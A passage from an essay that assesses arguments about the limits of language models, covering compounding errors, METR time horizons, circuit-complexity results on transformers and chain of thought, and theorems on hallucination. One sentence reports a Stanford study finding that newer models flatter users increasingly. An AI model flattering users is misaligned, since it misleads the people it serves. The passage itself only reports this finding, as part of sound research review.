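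Akshit Sinha and colleagues studied long tasks more directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). To measure execution alone, they removed the need for knowledge or planning. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns, even when smaller models were nearly perfect at the start.

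Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, and the models then made more new mistakes. Making the models larger did not fix this. LeCun's formula overestimates accuracy here, because e grows as errors lead to more errors. But models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem. In a single reply, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432.

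The title refers to a consequence of LeCun's own formula. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a short test, but it increases the task length at which a model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that reasoning models don't reason. They tested models on puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both failed completely. Near that size the reasoning models began to write less, although they had not reached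 their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named the model Claude Opus as co-author. He pointed out that the largest puzzles need more output than the models could produce. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, and at about ten tokens a move that is over 300,000 tokens, several times the limit of 64,000. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves, models wrote it correctly. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles were also impossible to solve. Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

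The complaint about unsolvable puzzles was correct, but output length explains only part of the failure. A follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers once every puzzle had a solution. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, which takes only 255 moves and fits easily within the output limit, so carrying out long procedures was a real weakness of those models.

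Engineers could work around this weakness. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported a solution to the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They gave each of the 1,048,575 moves to a fresh call to a language model, which saw the current position and the strategy but not the earlier moves. For each move they collected answers until one led by a set number of votes.

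Voting works best when errors are independent, and LeCun's formula is so severe because it assumes they are. If each attempt at a step is wrong 1% of the time, independently, a majority of three attempts is wrong at most 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five at most 0.001%. A task of 1,000 steps then succeeds at least 74% of the time with three attempts per step, and at least 99% with five. But Meyerson and colleagues had supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps themselves, and few tasks divide so neatly.

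### How long a task an agent can finish

Puzzle moves are very different from ordinary work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. It does not measure how long the agent takes, which is usually much less.

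When METR's Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes by the end of that year, according to episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026). By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

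METR added much longer tasks for its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. METR estimated most of the human times for the new tasks instead of measuring them, so the one-week figure is rough.

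In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* whether these results follow an exponential curve like LeCun's. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that a task would take a human, its success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. Ord found that this model fitted METR's first results fairly well. The model implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its 50% horizon.

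For GPT-5, a third of the horizon is 44 minutes, but tdo (2025) reports a measured figure of 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*. METR (2026) notes that its fitted curve has too few parameters to estimate the two horizons separately, so the discrepancy isn't strong evidence by itself.

Repeated attempts at the same task test this argument better. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run had an independent 50% chance of failing, all six would end the same way on only about 3% of tasks. So for most of these tasks, the outcome depended more on whether the model could do that particular task than on chance errors accumulating as it worked.

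Length also affects difficulty unevenly. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than 2-minute tasks, though difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, the 30-minute tasks would have been noticeably harder than the 2-minute ones.

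Even where Ord's curve fits, the failure rate has fallen nearly fiftyfold in under two years, although the tasks changed in between. The 50% horizon rose from 50 minutes, which corresponds to a 1.4% chance of failure per minute, to 40 hours, which corresponds to 0.03%. LeCun allowed for improvements in e, but the formula doesn't predict how fast they will come.

### Seventeen million checked lines

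On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he had found with Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day and announced the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

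If one line in a thousand had contained a lasting error, the chance of getting all 17 million lines right would have been less than 1 in 10^7,000. The error rate would have had to be below one line in 24 million for an even chance. Claude itself didn't need to be that accurate, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, and the model can try again.

The timing of checks matters a great deal. With a 1% error rate and a perfect check after every step, a task of 1,000 steps takes about 1,010 attempts at a step. If the only check comes at the end and can't show where the error is, the model needs about 23,000 attempts at the whole task, or 23 million steps. For a task of 10,000 steps, checking only at the end is hopeless, while checking after every step takes about 10,100 attempts at a step.

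The proof doesn't show that a model can write 17 million correct lines without help. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, and people had to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis. The argument also didn't need so much text. A version posted five days later had 76,000 lines, less than one two-hundredth as many, and checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions. The number of tokens in an answer is therefore a poor measure of how many chances there were to make an error.

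### Work that nobody can check cheaply

If a model makes an error in choosing a research question, the error may not become apparent for months, and no program will identify the faulty step. METR's November update included only a few tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers found none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Faisal, however, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

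Results from office work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task their models complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports Naam's estimates as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

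Some of that gap may have nothing to do with accumulating errors. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no one could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks are impossible or too badly described to attempt, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Under Ord's curve, this cuts the 80% horizon to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be. A factor of 33 or 41 is still hard to explain this way, and slow or expensive checking plausibly accounts for part of the rest.

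### LeCun's position and the five checks

LeCun repeated his conclusion at a New York University seminar in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he said that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and that nobody can make them factual or controllable.

But he has always had other arguments as well, and refuting the formula (1 − e)^n does not refute them. He objects that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. In his 2026 interview with Mitchell, he focused on what machines need to act in the physical world. He said that predicting the next piece of data works for language but not for video, where most details, such as ripples on a pond, are unpredictable and irrelevant. He wants systems that learn an abstract model of the world, use it to predict the results of possible actions,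 and choose the actions that lead to a goal. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours of practice, and that no AI system can.

The formula does badly on most of the five checks drawn from the 1990s. It does give an exact probability for the process it describes, so it isn't an upper bound that people mistook for a prediction. But that process is close to a worst case, because every mistake in it is fatal. The formula also counts errors per token rather than the consequential errors that remain at the end, which are what matter. It leaves out changes in training and surrounding tools that have let models correct themselves and let other programs check their work. On contrary measurements, people were already pointing to self-correction in 2023, and LeCun was still drawing the same conclusion two years later.

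He once came close to a testable forecast. In the March 2024 podcast, he expected many systems to become able to plan their answers "over the next few years", using a design extremely different from autoregressive language models. The first reasoning models appeared six months later. They work through a problem before answering, but they are still autoregressive and generate their reasoning one token at a time.

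## 2020 to 2026: proofs about what transformers can compute and learn

A model that writes out its reasoning can correct its errors and solve problems that it could not solve by answering immediately. Theorists have worked out how much the written steps help.

### A fixed number of layers

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of the numbers at earlier positions, with the most weight on the positions most relevant to it. The layer then changes the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the numbers at the final position give the probabilities for the next token. The model repeats this process, called a pass, for every token it writes.

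Each layer handles all positions at the same time, so transformers train quickly on many chips. But the number of layers stays the same however long the input is. Suppose a prompt describes five cups, says which one hides a ball, and lists 1,000 swaps of two cups. A person follows the ball one swap at a time. A model with 100 layers that followed one swap per layer could follow only the first 100 swaps.

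Some long tasks have shortcuts. Adding up 1,000 numbers seems to require 1,000 steps, each depending on the last, but attention can average all the numbers in one layer, and multiplying the average by 1,000 gives the total. Theorists therefore ask which problems have a shortcut that fits into a fixed number of layers.

In 2020, Michael Hahn proved that transformers can't recognise certain simple patterns, such as whether a phrase contains an even number of negations. But Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou point out in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) that these limits seem to apply only to unrealistically long inputs. Other researchers have found transformers that recognise these patterns reliably in practice.

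### The circuit class TC0

A more general answer comes from the theory of circuits, which are networks of simple gates that work on bits. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if threshold circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length n, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n.

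Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that for an input of length n, each number in the network has about log n bits of precision, which is enough to point to any position in the input. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can do the arithmetic of one layer, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the circuit for the whole network also has fixed depth.

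The result excludes a problem only if the problem lies outside TC0, which theorists believe but have not proved for most candidates. The table lists some candidates, each among the hardest problems in a class that contains TC0. Each lies outside TC0 if its class is strictly larger than TC0.

| Problem | Larger class | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Following any finite-state machine, such as the five cups | NC1 (circuits whose depth grows with log n) | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
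| Finding whether a route exists through one-way streets | NL (very little memory, with guessing) | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Solving linear equations exactly | P (time that grows as a power of n) | TC0 ≠ P |
| Finding whether any values make a logical formula true | NP (answers that are quick to check) | TC0 ≠ NP |
| Computing the permanent of a matrix | #P (counting solutions) | None |

The permanent of an n×n matrix is a sum of n! products of its entries. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that it lies outside a slightly stricter version of TC0, and *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) showed that transformers fall within that version. Together, these results prove that transformers can't compute the permanent, without relying on any unproven conjecture. Few chatbot users need to compute permanents, however.

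The other assumptions are still open. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, says only that the larger classes are "believed to be significantly more powerful" than TC0. Extending the list is also difficult. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how mastery of one concept depends on a deep tree of prerequisites, but leaves a question open for TC0 in general, and therefore for standard transformers.

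Merrill and Sabharwal noted that their theorem applies only to "large enough" inputs and exact answers, so a transformer may solve small cases easily. It also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output. They speculated that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, which could be a weakness of scaling. They added that the limits might help by steering training towards useful solutions, but had no evidence for this.

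### Looking up a fact about a fact

Peng and colleagues wanted an impossible task closer to everyday use, so they chose function composition, which means applying one lookup to the result of another. A prompt might list everyone's mother and every mother's profession, then ask for the profession of John's mother.

Their proof imagines three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows every mother's profession, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that the question is about Helen, so she has to send her whole list. With n people and n possible professions, that takes n log₂ n bits. For four people and four professions, there are 256 possible lists, so Faye needs 8 bits. If she sends only 7, she has 128 possible messages, so at least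 two lists share a message and Xavier can't tell them apart.

A single attention layer puts its tokens in Faye's position. Attention adds up contributions from all tokens, so everything that Faye's part of the prompt contributes to the answer comes down to a few sums. With H attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism), d numbers per head and p bits per number, these sums hold only H(d + 1)p bits. If that is less than n log₂ n, the layer must sometimes answer wrongly. For random lists and questions, its error rate is at least

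(n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p) / (3n log₂ n).

The largest version of GPT-3 has 96 heads per layer with 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, the sums hold about 198,000 bits, so the theorem starts to apply at about 14,350 people. With 20,000 people, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 10%. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens, far too few for such lists.

It also had 96 layers, while the theorem covers only one. With two layers, the first can find Helen's name and the second can look up her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't work for several layers. They give examples of language models that fail with much shorter lists, but the theorem can't explain those failures. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the argument to state-space models, an alternative to transformers, but also only for a single layer.

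For transformers with many layers, Peng and colleagues use conjectures like those in the table to explain why models had trouble with long multiplications and logic puzzles. They note that the argument applies only when the number of dependent steps exceeds roughly the logarithm of the prompt's length. They also warn that proofs of this kind "often vastly overestimate the capabilities" of the systems they describe. A real model can therefore fail at tasks well within a proven limit, and the absence of a theorem ruling out a task is no evidence that the task is easy.

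### What written steps add

If the model can write before it answers, it can keep track of the ball under the cups. After each swap it writes where the ball is, so the next step depends only on that note and the next swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a given number of written steps adds to what a transformer can compute. The limits in the table, except in the last row, again depend on standard conjectures.

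| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more at most; still not the one-way streets |
| About n | Any finite-state machine, including the cups |
| About n² | The one-way streets as well |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The proofs of the positive results show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording the symbol the machine writes and the direction it moves. To find the symbol at the machine's current place on the tape, the transformer uses attention to retrieve the last token that recorded a change there.

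In related work from 2024, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues limited transformers to a fixed precision. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), they showed that writing out steps lets a constant-depth transformer solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. They also use a slightly idealised form of attention. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a large model probably can't make as many passes as the hardest problems in P would take. Still, more passes can overcome a limit on what a transformer can do in one pass, if somebody is willing to pay for them.

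Transformers can also compute in steps without writing them out in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looped transformers, which repeatedly pass their internal numbers through the same layers. Earlier work showed that they can carry out any deterministic computation that written steps allow, using one repetition per written step.

### How many steps a problem needs

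Peng and colleagues proved that some limits remain even when a transformer can write out intermediate steps. They studied chains of lookups, such as finding the mother of the mother of the mother of John. The number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least in proportion to √(n/Hdp), where n is the number of people in the list, H is the number of attention heads, d is the dimension of each head and p is the number of bits of precision. With the constant of 1/100 that appears in their proof, a layer of GPT-3's size would need a list of about two billion people before the bound required even one step. At realistic sizes, this lower bound is as vacuous as the upper bounds of the 1990s.

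*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, November 2026) proved that transformers can solve more problems when allowed enough extra chain-of-thought steps. Let r(n) be the number of steps allowed for an input of length n, where r(n) grows at least as fast as n. For any ε > 0, some yes-or-no problems can be solved with about r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not with any fixed multiple of r(n). For example, transformers can solve more problems with n^1.01 steps than with any fixed multiple of n.

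The proof uses two known results. A Turing machine can simulate a transformer's t written steps in at most about t³ steps, and a transformer can simulate t Turing machine steps with about t written steps. If transformers could solve no more problems with t⁹ written steps than with t, then Turing machines could solve no more problems with t⁹ steps than with about t³. This contradicts a 1965 theorem by Hartmanis and Stearns, which shows that computers can solve more problems when given more time.

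Le and colleagues get from a ninth power down to 1 + ε by padding the input with meaningless symbols. Padding leaves the amount of work unchanged but makes it smaller relative to the input's length. If a slightly larger budget never helped, then by padding, the next slightly larger budget wouldn't help either, and so on up to the ninth power, which would contradict the ninth-power result.

The theorem doesn't identify which practical problems need the extra steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* mentions other work that calculates the minimum number of steps for various natural algorithmic problems.

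External tools raise the limit again. A model that can run code can write a ten-line program and have an ordinary computer track the ball, instead of writing down the ball's position 1,000 times. The model then needs only enough steps to write a correct program and read the result. Earlier theoretical work, which Merrill and Sabharwal cite, had already shown that a transformer with an external memory could simulate a Turing machine. The problems that remain out of reach are those that would take any computer too long to solve.

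### "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, reach a much stronger conclusion from a simpler argument. They estimate that a language model performs about N²·d arithmetic operations on a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers. A task that needs more operations can't be completed with fewer. They conclude that if a prompt contains a task for which the number of operations grows as n³ or faster, where n is smaller than N, a language model or an agent based on one will "unavoidably hallucinate".

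N²·d describes how the work grows for a single pass on very long prompts. An agent makes one pass for each token it writes, so writing 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved two years earlier that a transformer can solve any problem in P, including those whose difficulty grows as n³, if it may write enough steps. The part of the conclusion about agents is therefore false unless something limits how long they run, even though nobody can do a task in fewer steps than it requires.

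The estimate is also far too low for short prompts. Sikka and Sikka measured about 109 billion operations when a small Llama model read 17 tokens. N²·d gives less than a million, with d equal to the model's 3,072 numbers per token. Nearly all the operations come from multiplying by the model's 3 billion weights, which the formula leaves out.

One of their examples, matrix multiplication, doesn't exceed their threshold of N²·d. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices takes a million multiplications by the schoolbook method, which grows as n³. But the prompt has to contain all 20,000 entries, so N² alone is at least 400 million. Tracking the cups takes only one small update per swap, far below the threshold, yet a single pass probably can't do it. For a single pass, the number of steps that must happen in sequence matters more than the total number of operations.

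Sikka and Sikka also argue that agents can't check each other's work, because checking a task of this difficulty would take at least n³ operations as well. Matrix multiplication is again a counterexample. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found that a program can check a claimed product C of two matrices A and B by picking a random list x of 0s and 1s and comparing C·x with A·(B·x). This takes only about 3n² multiplications. A wrong product fails the test at least half the time, so twenty tests, each with a new random list, miss it less than once in a million.

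Their main example is checking a travelling salesperson's claim to have the shortest route through 20 cities. Comparing it with every other route would mean examining nearly 10¹⁷ routes. They rule out any cleverer method, but a standard one from the 1960s needs only about 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. Proving that a route through several hundred cities is the shortest can be very hard, but it is hard for people and ordinary software too.

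Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the problem, and promise a more rigorous analysis later. One reason they give is that each pass still has the same complexity, but the 2023 theorem answers this objection. The other is that the budget for reasoning tokens is far too small for many complex tasks. This is a fair point about any fixed budget, and Le and colleagues' theorem makes it rigorous. But budgets change, and Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities".

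### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

A transformer that could in principle solve a problem still has to learn to solve it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that no method can learn human-like behavior from data in a realistic amount of time.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program of limited size that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. She only needs to succeed with a probability that isn't negligible. They call this problem AI-by-Learning.

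Their proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples with yes-or-no answers, chosen so that either a short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, so theorists expect that no fast method exists.

Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, that would show that a good program exists, and if repeated attempts all failed, that would show that none does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no fast learning method can exist.

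Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built "within the next few decades or so" is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. Unlike most arguments about AI's limits, this forecast has a rough date, but nobody could score it without a test of what counts as human-like.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap between the informal argument and the proof. In the informal argument, the data come from human behaviour, but in the proof the learning method has to work on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from almost any source that a computer can sample quickly. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail on those examples. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn from every such source, which theorists have known in some form since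 the 1980s.

He points out that nothing in the proof depends on human behaviour. Replacing human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet photographs would imply that no network can learn those labels, although one had done so twelve years earlier. The same reasoning would rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower limit on the real difficulty because they gave Dr. Ingenia many advantages. But requiring her method to work on almost any source makes her task much harder, and they don't show that the advantages outweigh this added difficulty. Blum and Rivest's proof that training a three-unit network is NP-complete, published in a journal in 1992, also concerns the worst data anyone could construct.

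Guerzhoy thinks repairing the proof would require a precise definition of human-like behaviour and an account of inductive bias, since a method suited to human data might succeed where a blind search fails. One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out algorithms that are impossible to learn from their inputs and outputs alone, such as encryption with a secret key. But people do such work with pen and paper, and learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable.

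Language models also provide evidence against the conclusion. They predict how people continue new texts, which is a kind of human behaviour, far better than chance, and AI-by-Learning requires no more than that. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem concerns how the computation required grows as situations become more complex. They attribute the apparent success of existing systems to weak tests, and write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't "testing it critically enough". That makes the claim hard to refute, because any success can be attributed to an easy test. According to Radboud University, two of them argued again in 2026 that psychologists can't rely on AI models as a shortcut to understanding cognition. This could be right even if the theorem doesn't apply to human data.

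Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also call artificial general intelligence mathematically impossible. They argue that human intelligence comes from complex systems whose behaviour no computer model can capture, and that high benchmark scores partly reflect leaked questions and badly built tests. But a system may not need to model a brain to match what the brain does, just as a chess program doesn't need to model a grandmaster. Inflated scores would weaken the evidence for rapid progress without showing that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

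### Skalse's arguments against scaling

When ChatGPT was new, Joar Skalse's forum post *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* collected ten objections to scaling that don't rely on theorems. He argued against the view that larger versions of existing language models, with minor additions, would be enough for general intelligence. He didn't think his arguments refuted this view, and he gave substantial probability to both short and long timelines.

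Three of them are general warnings about forecasting. People have often misjudged which problems are hard for machines, fluent language makes a system look more intelligent than it is, and a method that solves the easy version of a problem may never solve the full one. These are good reasons for wide uncertainty but not for pessimism, since pessimists have misjudged difficulty too.

Skalse then criticises the usual argument for scaling, that prediction will keep improving until it is good enough for anything. A table that stores every sentence it has seen would also keep improving with endless data and memory, but nobody expects it to become intelligent. The argument therefore depends on how much data and computing power a given improvement takes. This is correct, and it makes measured scaling curves more useful to a forecaster than a proof that a method would eventually succeed. Skalse also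 doubts that a system trained to predict text must learn the reasoning behind it. A commenter replies that the simplest way to predict text that contains reasoning may be to reproduce the reasoning.

Skalse's direct arguments concern how networks represent what they know. He suggested that intelligent systems need something like a program with variables, whereas most neural networks are more like fixed circuits. The circuit theorems make this distinction precise. They show that a transformer is a fixed circuit in a single pass, but that one that writes out intermediate steps can run any program for as many steps as it is allowed. The commenter made this point about written reasoning, and Skalse agreed that written reasoning brought networks much closer to reasoning with variables, though he didn't know whether it was enough.

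A network that can represent a program won't necessarily learn it. Skalse's example is a fully connected network trained to copy binary numbers. If it trains only on odd numbers, whose last digit is always 1, it won't reliably copy even numbers. This claim concerns inductive bias, which the history of large networks suggests is the right thing to examine. The commenter mainly objected that most of the arguments would apply equally to human brains, which also consist of simple units and forget. Skalse answered that brains probably don't learn by gradient descent, so they may end up with different representations.

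Some of Skalse's evidence is now outdated. He noted that GPT-3 could play chess but couldn't find its way through a maze described in words, even one with about five locations. His last argument was that a model can't keep adding to its long-term memory without losing older knowledge, which was a real limitation of the training methods of the time. Another commenter thought developers could overcome it by regularly retraining models on their conversations. Skalse replied that this would fall far short of what human-level cognition requires.

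### The five checks

The table applies the five questions drawn from the 1990s to each main argument. A "yes" counts against using that argument for a forecast about AI systems as people now run them.

| Argument | Upper bound read as a prediction? | Worst case taken as typical? | Wrong quantity? | Methods and tools assumed fixed? | Contrary measurements discounted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass stays within TC0 | No | Partly: exact answers on all long inputs | Yes, if the model writes steps | Yes | No |
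| One layer can't compose long lists | No | No: random lists | Yes: real models have many layers | Yes | No |
| *Hallucination Stations* | No | Yes | Yes: operations in one pass | Yes | Partly: reasoning models |
| AI-by-Learning | No | Yes | Yes: learning from almost any source | No: covers every method | Yes |
| Skalse's arguments | No | No | Partly: word prediction alone | Partly: GPT-3's training | No |

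These arguments all concern what is impossible or unlikely, so they don't involve the earlier error of reading an upper bound on test error as a prediction. Most of their mistakes come from applying a theorem about one pass, one layer or the worst data source to a whole system.

The TC0 theorem is true and still useful to engineers. If an application must answer immediately, without written steps or tools, its designers shouldn't expect reliable results on long chains of dependent steps. The theorems about written steps imply that harder problems can require more computation when the model is used, however well it is trained.

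Reading both of Merrill and Sabharwal's papers would have given a forecaster a good hint about where progress might come from. They published the theorem about written steps in October 2023, eleven months before the first reasoning models appeared.

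## 2023 to 2026: proofs that language models must hallucinate or degrade

Writing out more steps helps a model work out an answer, but it can't supply a fact that was missing from the training data. A language model asked for a stranger's birthday may give a date anyway. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a hallucination, and some have proved that hallucinations are unavoidable under certain conditions. Others have shown that models can get worse when they train on the output of earlier models. People cite both kinds of result as reasons to expect language models to stay unreliable, or even decline.

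### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied facts that follow no pattern, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assumed ideal training data, in which every document is true and contains at most one such fact.

Suppose the data contain ten statements of birthdays. Four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three give the birthdays of three people who appear nowhere else. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often the next statement will be about somebody new by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once by the total number of statements. Here the estimate is three in ten, because if we set aside each statement in turn, only those three give a fact that is missing from the other nine.

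If the model generated only the five birthday statements in its data, it would be badly calibrated, because it would give them a total probability of 100% when they make up only about 70% of real statements. A calibrated model has to give the other 30% or so to statements about other people's birthdays, and it has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing each date correctly. About 30% of its statements are therefore false.

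With probability at least 99%, the general bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300·F/H − 7/√n,

where F is the number of true facts of this kind, H is the number of plausible falsehoods and n is the number of documents. For birthdays there are only 364 falsehoods for every fact, so the third term is 82 percentage points and the bound is usually vacuous. It works better for lunches, which combine a person, a date, a food and a place in far more ways.

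In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a version that covers questions and answers and also applies to birthdays. If there are 100 million training examples and 20% of them give a birthday that appears only once, a perfectly calibrated model must answer wrongly at least 18.0% of the time. They also showed that some calibrated method errs at most 20.1% of the time. These limits are about two percentage points apart, much closer than Baum and Haussler's limits on the number of training examples.

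Kalai and colleagues treat arbitrary facts as a special case of high VC dimension. Birthdays follow no pattern, so random labels are a good model for them, although such labels were a misleading model for pictures of digits.

The 2023 theorem also assumes that the facts missing from the data are, on average, equally likely to appear in real text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption, the bound becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough. With a billion documents, it would be informative only if falsehoods outnumbered facts by more than 300 billion to one.

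The theorem gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in references to published articles, which usually appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala made this point when invented references were the best-known hallucinations, and a court had fined lawyers $5,000 for citing cases that didn't exist. The Russian magazine TechInsider has since reported on a Stanford study that tracked models' known weaknesses over time (Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*). The study found that the newest models hardly ever invent references. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three got worse, including flattery of the user.

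Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warned readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Their bound applies to a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further, which can reduce hallucinations but make the model less calibrated. The 2025 paper is more explicit, with a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". Illinois Tech's library nevertheless lists that paper as a source in its guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, where it tells students that hallucinations are inevitable but may become rarer.

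### A truth built to contradict every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved a result about hallucination that covers every model a computer can run, whatever its design or training data. The proof does not depend on calibration or arbitrary facts.

The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It numbers all the models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, the proof defines the correct answer to question n as one that none of the first n models gives. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and on every later question.

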